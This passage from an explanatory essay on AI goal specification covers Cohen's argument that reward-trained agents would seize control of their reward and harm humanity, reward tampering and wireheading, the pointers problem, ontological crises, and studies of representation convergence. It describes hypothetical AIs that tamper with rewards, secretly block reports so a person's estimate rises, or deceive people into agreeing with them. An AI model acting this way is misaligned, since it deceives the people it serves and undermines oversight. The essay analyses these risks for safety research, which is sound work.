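The first four assumptions concern whether the agent will try to control its reward, and the last two concern whether it will succeed. Cohen concludes that an agent that meets all six and plans over the long term would kill everyone. As worded, the assumptions don't cover harm to people, so the conclusion also requires either that securing the reward would use up what people need to live or that the agent would remove people as a threat.

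The most disputed point is whether an agent trained by reward has reward as its goal. Critics say that training reinforces whatever behaviour led to reward, which may produce an agent that wants to win at chess and has no interest in the reward signal. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, the agent must work out what produces the score and then pursue that, so it must be able to seek reward deliberately. Because this strategy worked in games, the agent would at least consider it elsewhere.

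This shows that a versatile agent must be able to treat reward as evidence of success, but not that it would keep pursuing reward after learning that the evidence was false. For example, a person who plays a new game for points may not want to edit the scoreboard. Cohen attributes this restraint in humans to innate drives, which an agent trained only by reward would lack. Neither side has tested the question on agents as capable as those the argument describes.

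Hibbard's agent gets its goal as a description instead of inferring it from rewards, so the argument does not apply to it directly. But the agent still has to match the description to its model. "John Smith is healthy" might match the variable for his body or the one for his medical record, and the two agree as long as nobody falsifies the record. In both designs, something other than observation has to make the agent prefer the intended variable. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for design principles that remove the incentive to tamper. Cohen objects that their solution to tampering with a reward function's inputs works only if the designers can give the agent a correct model of its environment, which is possible in chess but not in the physical world.

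### Search inside the model

The forum post *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* extends the concern to any agent that plans. Such an agent searches its model for the plan with the best predicted outcome, so it optimizes the prediction and improves the world only to the extent that the model is right. For example, when two strong chess programs play each other, both sometimes estimate that they are slightly ahead. Each steers toward positions it rates highly, which leads the game to positions where their ratings disagree.

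The post adds that an agent may know its model is wrong and still follow it, because it uses the model's predictions to decide whether to correct the model. Suppose a robot's model contains a false rule that entering the storeroom ends in disaster, worth −10, when entering is actually worth 5. When the robot considers deleting the rule, it predicts that it would then enter the storeroom. It evaluates that outcome with its current model, which still contains the rule, and gets −10, so it keeps the rule.

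The same reasoning can protect an agent from wireheading. In the post, an agent foresees that a wireheading action would bring strong reinforcement and eventually erase everything else it values, so the action is a mistake by its present goals. Hibbard makes this argument about addictive drugs. Hibbard's earlier paper proves a version of it, showing that an agent never replaces its utility function if it rewrites itself only for a strict gain in expected utility and the environment can't read or change its program.

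Hibbard denies that the proof also implies that the agent won't improve its model. The agent can't use its old model to predict whether a new one would be better, so it learns the better model from its history, in the first of the two steps above. In that design, the agent doesn't choose whether to correct its model, so its goals don't affect the correction. The post's example works only because it assumes that the training process deliberately leaves the false rule alone. The post's claim about correcting models therefore holds for agents that decide whether to update, but not for agents that update automatically.

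A reader of the post also objects that corporations have very imperfect models of tax law, yet pay less tax over time because they try things and learn from the results. Feedback from the world can correct a search by trial and error, provided that the agent can survive its mistakes and see their results.

### Three ways a goal can relate to a model

Every agent that plans must plan in some model. Hibbard writes that utility would ideally be computed from the actual state of the environment, which is impossible. Optimizing inside a model is therefore not a defect in itself, and careful engineers do it too, but it matters how the model gets its content.

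Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a river, and each bridge is actually open on 30% of days. A delivery is worth 9 if the bridge is open and 1 if it is closed.

- Evidence alone sets the model. The robot has watched one bridge for ten days, found it open on three, and estimates a probability of 0.30. It would make the same estimate if it preferred closed bridges.
- The goal also shapes the model. The robot weights each outcome by its value, as the models biased toward high return do. Its estimate is 0.3 × 9 / (0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.79.
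- Search selects the model's errors. The robot has honest ten-day records for 20 bridges and picks the bridge with the best one. On average, the best of 20 such records shows 5.8 open days, so the robot expects its chosen bridge to be open with a probability of about 0.58.

| How the estimate arises | Estimate after ten days | Estimate after a long period of use |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone | 0.30 | 0.30 |
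| Outcomes weighted by value | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Best of 20 honest records | 0.58 | 0.30 for the chosen bridge |

A model based only on evidence can still be wrong. Ten days may be unrepresentative, and the sensors may miss something important. But the errors aren't biased towards what the robot wants, and more of the right evidence reduces them.

Even when a robot's model is accurate overall, a search for plans can find one whose result the model predicts wrongly, as happened with the planners that exploited errors in their world models. The forecast is coherent because it follows from the model, but carrying out the plan and recording the result reveals the error. The danger is greatest when the first attempt can't be undone or nobody observes the outcome.

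A coherent but false model is most likely to form and last when the agent's goal shapes it. For example, the value-weighted estimate stays at 0.79 with more data because the error comes from the weighting. A designer who knows about the weighting can correct for it elsewhere, as Eysenbach and colleagues do in the reward. The robot that keeps its false rule about the storeroom and the chess agent that loses on purpose are also examples. The chess agent updates its beliefs correctly from the reading, but its goal determined what the reading would be.

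Goals can influence a model in this way even when the agent updates it automatically and never tampers with anything, because goals determine where the agent goes and what it sees. Suppose one of the 20 bridges is open on 90% of days but happened to be closed on most of the days the robot watched. The robot expects the bridge to be closed, so it has no reason to go there, collects no new evidence, and never corrects the error. If it had instead overestimated how often the bridge is open, it would have gone there and corrected the error. Hibbard's agents start with a training period in which they act only to learn, and Hibbard suggests that in many real settings they should then alternate between learning and pursuing their goal.

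## Goals whose variables do not match the world

A goal can refer to a variable that has a familiar name in a model but no exact counterpart in the world. Hibbard's agents face this problem when nothing in their learned model matches the description of their goal. The robot that chose between bridges did not face it, because "open" referred to something definite even if the robot could misjudge how often a bridge was open.

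### When the best fit is not the thing named

In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt (2017) calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true distribution of the data, and mis-specified if none does. The parameters that predict best are normally the true ones if the model is well-specified and there is enough data, but they depend on where the data come from if the model is mis-specified.

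Suppose the true relationship is y = x², and an analyst fits a straight line. If the values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the best line has a slope of 2. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 4, the best slope is 6. Each line is typically off by only about 0.3 in its own range, but at x = 4 the first line predicts 7.3, while the true value is 16. More data from the same range would not help, because the true relationship has no single slope.

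The problem is harder to notice when the model contains a hidden variable with a meaningful name. In one of Steinhardt's examples, a model uses people's purchases to infer how much they value various drinks, but has no information about the weather. For illustration, let U be the value of a cold drink minus the value of a hot one, and let the chance of buying the cold one be 1/(1 + e^(−U)). Suppose U is 3 on warm days and −3 on cool days, but the model assumes that U is constant.

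| Warm days in the data | Cold drinks bought | Inferred U |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | −1.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 77% | 1.2 |

Each estimate predicts overall sales exactly but is wrong on every day. In the middle row, the model describes someone who doesn't care which drink they get, so an assistant that maximized U might well serve hot chocolate in a heatwave. If the data also recorded who wore sunglasses, the model would treat sunglasses as a cause of liking cold drinks.

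Economists face the same difficulty. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2025) considers models that impose more conditions on the data than they have parameters. Suppose a model requires two measurements to have the same average θ, but their averages are 2 and 4. Equal weights give θ = 3, and giving the first measurement three times the weight gives 2.5. When the model is mis-specified, as it is here, the weights determine which quantity the analyst is estimating, whereas in a correct model they would affect only the precision of the estimate.

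As a remedy, Steinhardt suggests requiring good predictions in many hypothetical situations, including those that follow an intervention. Any aspect of U that would affect a choice in one of those situations would then have to be right. Steinhardt admits it is unclear how to train for this, since nobody observes the hypothetical cases. One reader objects that a capable learner wouldn't keep fitting a line to a parabola, because it would consider other curves. That answers the first example, but another reader doubts that any model of human preferences could be well-specified without describing every neuron.

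### Utility as a function of latent variables

Steinhardt's concern is the AI's model. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that the person's own model causes a worse problem, because AI designers can't choose it. Wentworth represents the person as an ideal Bayesian agent with a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which. The agent picks the action a that maximizes

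E[u(X) | do(a)]

where X stands for all the variables in the model, u is the utility function, and do(a) means that the agent sets the action itself. Most of the variables are latent, like the condition of the unseen dogs in Hibbard's example. People care about the actual values of such variables, for example the happiness of strangers, and not about their own estimates.

An AI that optimizes the estimates can therefore go wrong. Suppose someone wants a distant village to be healthy, and there is a 50% chance that it is. If there is illness, a report reaches them 80% of the time. Hearing no report then raises their estimate to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83, and a report lowers it to 0.

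| What the AI does | Chance that the village is healthy | The person's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sends medicine, with the person's knowledge | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Secretly blocks all reports | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Wentworth gives the example of an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns that they prefer worlds where mass killings stay out of the news.

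The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. Nobody who cares about the village would choose to block the reports. But this works only if the person has an accurate model of the world that can represent the action, and can work out the action's consequences. Someone from a premodern society, for example, may have no way to think about genetic engineering.

Watching the person's choices doesn't settle the matter either. A comment on Wentworth's post shows that for any utility function over latent variables, there is another over observations and actions alone that leads to identical behaviour:

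u′(o, a) = E[u(X) | o, do(a)]

In the village example, u′ assigns silence a value of 0.83 if the AI does nothing and 0.50 if it blocks the reports. An AI that had only seen cases without blocking could easily learn that silence is always worth 0.83. Choices also provide no information about variables they can't affect, such as the happiness of people the agent will never influence.

The village's health is a fact whether or not anyone knows it. Wentworth also considers a harder case, in which a person wants ghosts to be happy. The person wants the ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts for an AI to make happier. An AI that plans with the person's model will predict poorly, while a better model may not contain the inputs to the person's utility function. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as working out which variables in the environment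 or in another model, if any, correspond to the latent variables in the agent's model, and what "correspond" means.

### Translation, trust and motivation

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski changes the example because one could reply that nobody needs to make nonexistent ghosts happy. The new example is a society that justifies honesty, diligence and the ban on murdering relatives by their effect on the ghosts of its ancestors. A member who stopped believing in ghosts could keep these values without the justification, drop them all, or try to work out which ones the belief had distorted. If the person already knows and trusts how they would react, the AI can follow that reaction. The case is harder if the person doesn't trust their reaction and would want to think it through first.

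The problem can also arise without a false belief in the supernatural, as in Demski's other example, depression. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists regard it as a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. An AI that models the individual symptoms and their interactions might have no variable for depression. It shouldn't convince people that depression has been cured, and it would waste its knowledge if it went back to the cruder model of a single condition.

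Wentworth favours translating between the two models, with an explicit error when nothing matches, and expects this to work in most cases. Demski doubts that a good translation always exists and proposes instead that people should have reason to believe the AI's estimate of depression tracks the truth. For example, someone can trust a leading psychiatrist's judgement of depression over their own without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. The estimate has to track the condition rather than the person's opinion of it, because an AI could deceive the person into agreeing with its estimate. This standard works better than translation when a variable has no counterpart, but it relies on people judging correctly which experts to trust.

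In the comments on Wentworth's post, a reader named Richard argues that the post combines the problem of identifying the right variable with the "motivation problem" of making an AI care about that variable. According to Richard, a highly capable AI will understand English, so people can identify the variable by describing it, but the motivation problem remains. For example, an alien might understand human happiness perfectly after a long conversation and still be indifferent to it.

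Wentworth replies that even if a variable exists inside the AI, people still need some way to refer to it when they build a training signal. Suppose an AI's goal is to have a button pressed, and its user promises to press the button in return for a fusion reactor design. The AI may know exactly what the user wants and still deliver a design with side effects that the user will notice only after pressing the button. Another reader, Adam, doubts that the variable would exist inside the AI, since the AI could use the same word for a different concept, as successive theories in physics have done with "gravity".

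Richard's distinction is useful because different evidence bears on each part. A system that answers questions about happiness well probably has a suitable variable, but its answers don't show that its goal depends on that variable. The distinction doesn't remove Wentworth's difficulty, because an AI with a goal about ghosts would have nothing to optimize even if it understood the word "ghost" perfectly.

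### Carrying a goal over to a new model

An agent can run into the same problem on its own when it replaces its model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states and objects a model contains. For example, an agent whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature might define temperature by the movement of atoms. It would need a new definition if it adopted a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects.

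De Blanc offers a method for models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A matrix A holds the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A map φ assigns to every state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one, and the utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it maps to:

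U₁(s) = Σ φ(s₀ | s) U₀(s₀), summed over the old states s₀

To find φ, the method also fits a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse. Each model should be able to simulate the other: translating a new state into the old model, taking an action there, and translating back should give nearly the same result as taking the action in the new model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the maps minimize

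Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D adds up the KL divergences between matching columns. (The paper's printed formula has an extra factor in both sensor terms that doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The terms above follow its text.)

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, but can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. A simple search from ten random starting points gave the map in the second column. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the old third location.

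| New location | Old location | Utility, goal at the right end | Utility, goal at the old third location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal at the right end carries over because both models contain a place with that sensor reading. "The third location" has no exact counterpart in the new model, so the method chooses the place one step from the right end and gives the middle half credit. This is reasonable, but an agent that had cared about being three places from the left would want the middle.

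De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. It also doesn't cover continuous models, new sensors or a change in the length of a time step. The design creates two further limits. If two old states have the same readings and matching transitions, swapping them in φ doesn't change the score, so the method can't determine which of them the agent valued. And φ always returns some distribution over old states, even if the old model described nothing real. Suppose that in the old model, angry ghosts make a house creak, and in the new one, wind does. If the models otherwise have the same structure, φ matches "windy" with "ghosts angry", so an agent that wanted the ghosts to be contented will now put up windbreaks to shield the house from the wind.

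A large remaining mismatch between the models could be a warning in other cases, but here the mismatch is zero. Structure alone can't show whether the agent would accept wind in place of ghosts, which supports Demski's view that the answer depends on what the person would endorse.

A review of Wentworth's post suggests avoiding the crisis by building the translation in from the start. The agent's goal is defined in one basic model, whose dynamics are left partly open. The agent considers a more detailed model only if it comes with a map back to the basic one. The goal then always has a value, but the designer has to choose a basic model broad enough to fit whatever the agent discovers.

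### Whether different learners find the same variables

These problems would matter less if different learners usually arrived at the same variables. Wentworth thinks many concepts are shared between learners. "Tree", for example, names a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and an alien could notice that studying one tree gives information about others.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove when one agent's variable is guaranteed to match another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables. Each agent's latent must explain the whole connection between the observations, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, exactly when hers can also be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Wentworth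 and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example, because it can be measured from any large portion of the gas.

To see why the second condition is necessary, suppose Alice's latent is whether a road is icy, and X₁ and X₂ are the reports of two cameras that are each wrong 10% of the time. Bob may use the first camera's report as his latent. This latent explains the connection between the reports in the technical sense, and Bob makes the same predictions as Alice, but it is wrong about the ice 10% of the time. If X₁ and X₂ are instead the reports of two groups of 25 such cameras, with independent errors, a majority vote in either group is wrong less than once in a million cases. Whether the road is icy is then nearly a natural latent, and any latent Bob uses to explain the connection must almost determine it.

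The guarantee is therefore strongest for things that leave many separate traces, and a stranger's private happiness may leave very few. Natural latents also don't always exist, and the theorem puts no limit on how complicated the function from Bob's latent to Alice's can be. The theorem describes ideal learners, as do the proofs that training can recover an environment's true variables.

Evidence about real networks comes mostly from tests of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. The main test uses 1,024 captioned images and compares each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two representations. The score is the share of neighbours common to both lists, and it rose with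 the capability of the language model.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with a much larger pool of possible neighbours. The score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, to 0.008 with 15 million, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 items tested. Scores for pairs of models of the same kind stayed stable as the pool grew. In a small pool, any picture of a car may be the nearest neighbour of another, but in a large pool the image model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organize the details differently.

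In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested how much of the similarity between models' representations arises by chance. Larger models have wider representations, which look more alike even when they are unrelated, and more layers, which give researchers more pairs from which to report the best match. The researchers measured this effect by shuffling the pairing of images and captions. When they corrected for it, the trend toward global similarity largely disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that relational structure converges globally as well as locally.

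Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree because they measure different things. A fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance in a larger pool, which explains at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found. The correction for chance can also mislead when applied to the best-matching pair of layers. For one family of language models, it changed a trend of 0.68 with model size to −0.85, but the trend kept its sign when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers. About 88% of the shared links used as evidence of global structure just join an item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues regard global convergence as an open question.

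Agreement on broad categories is encouraging for a goal that refers to trees or cars, but less so for one that depends on a fine distinction, such as whether a smile is sincere. None of these scores show which variable in one model corresponds to a given variable in another.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a model directly for a single variable, gravitational force. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the orbits of planets, and it did so accurately even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on each planet. A planet's successive positions determine its acceleration, and therefore the direction of the force, so the input contained most of what the task required. The predicted forces were still poor, and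 the formula that best described them made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up investigating the cause, reports that the failure persisted with 20 billion tokens of training data.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on the board game Othello. They fitted these networks to many small artificial datasets in which the answer depended only on the position of the pieces, then checked whether the networks treated identical positions alike and different ones differently. The networks had learned to predict legal moves, and they tended to treat different positions similarly when the same moves were legal next. A goal that depended on where the pieces were would have required a distinction that the networks made only weakly.
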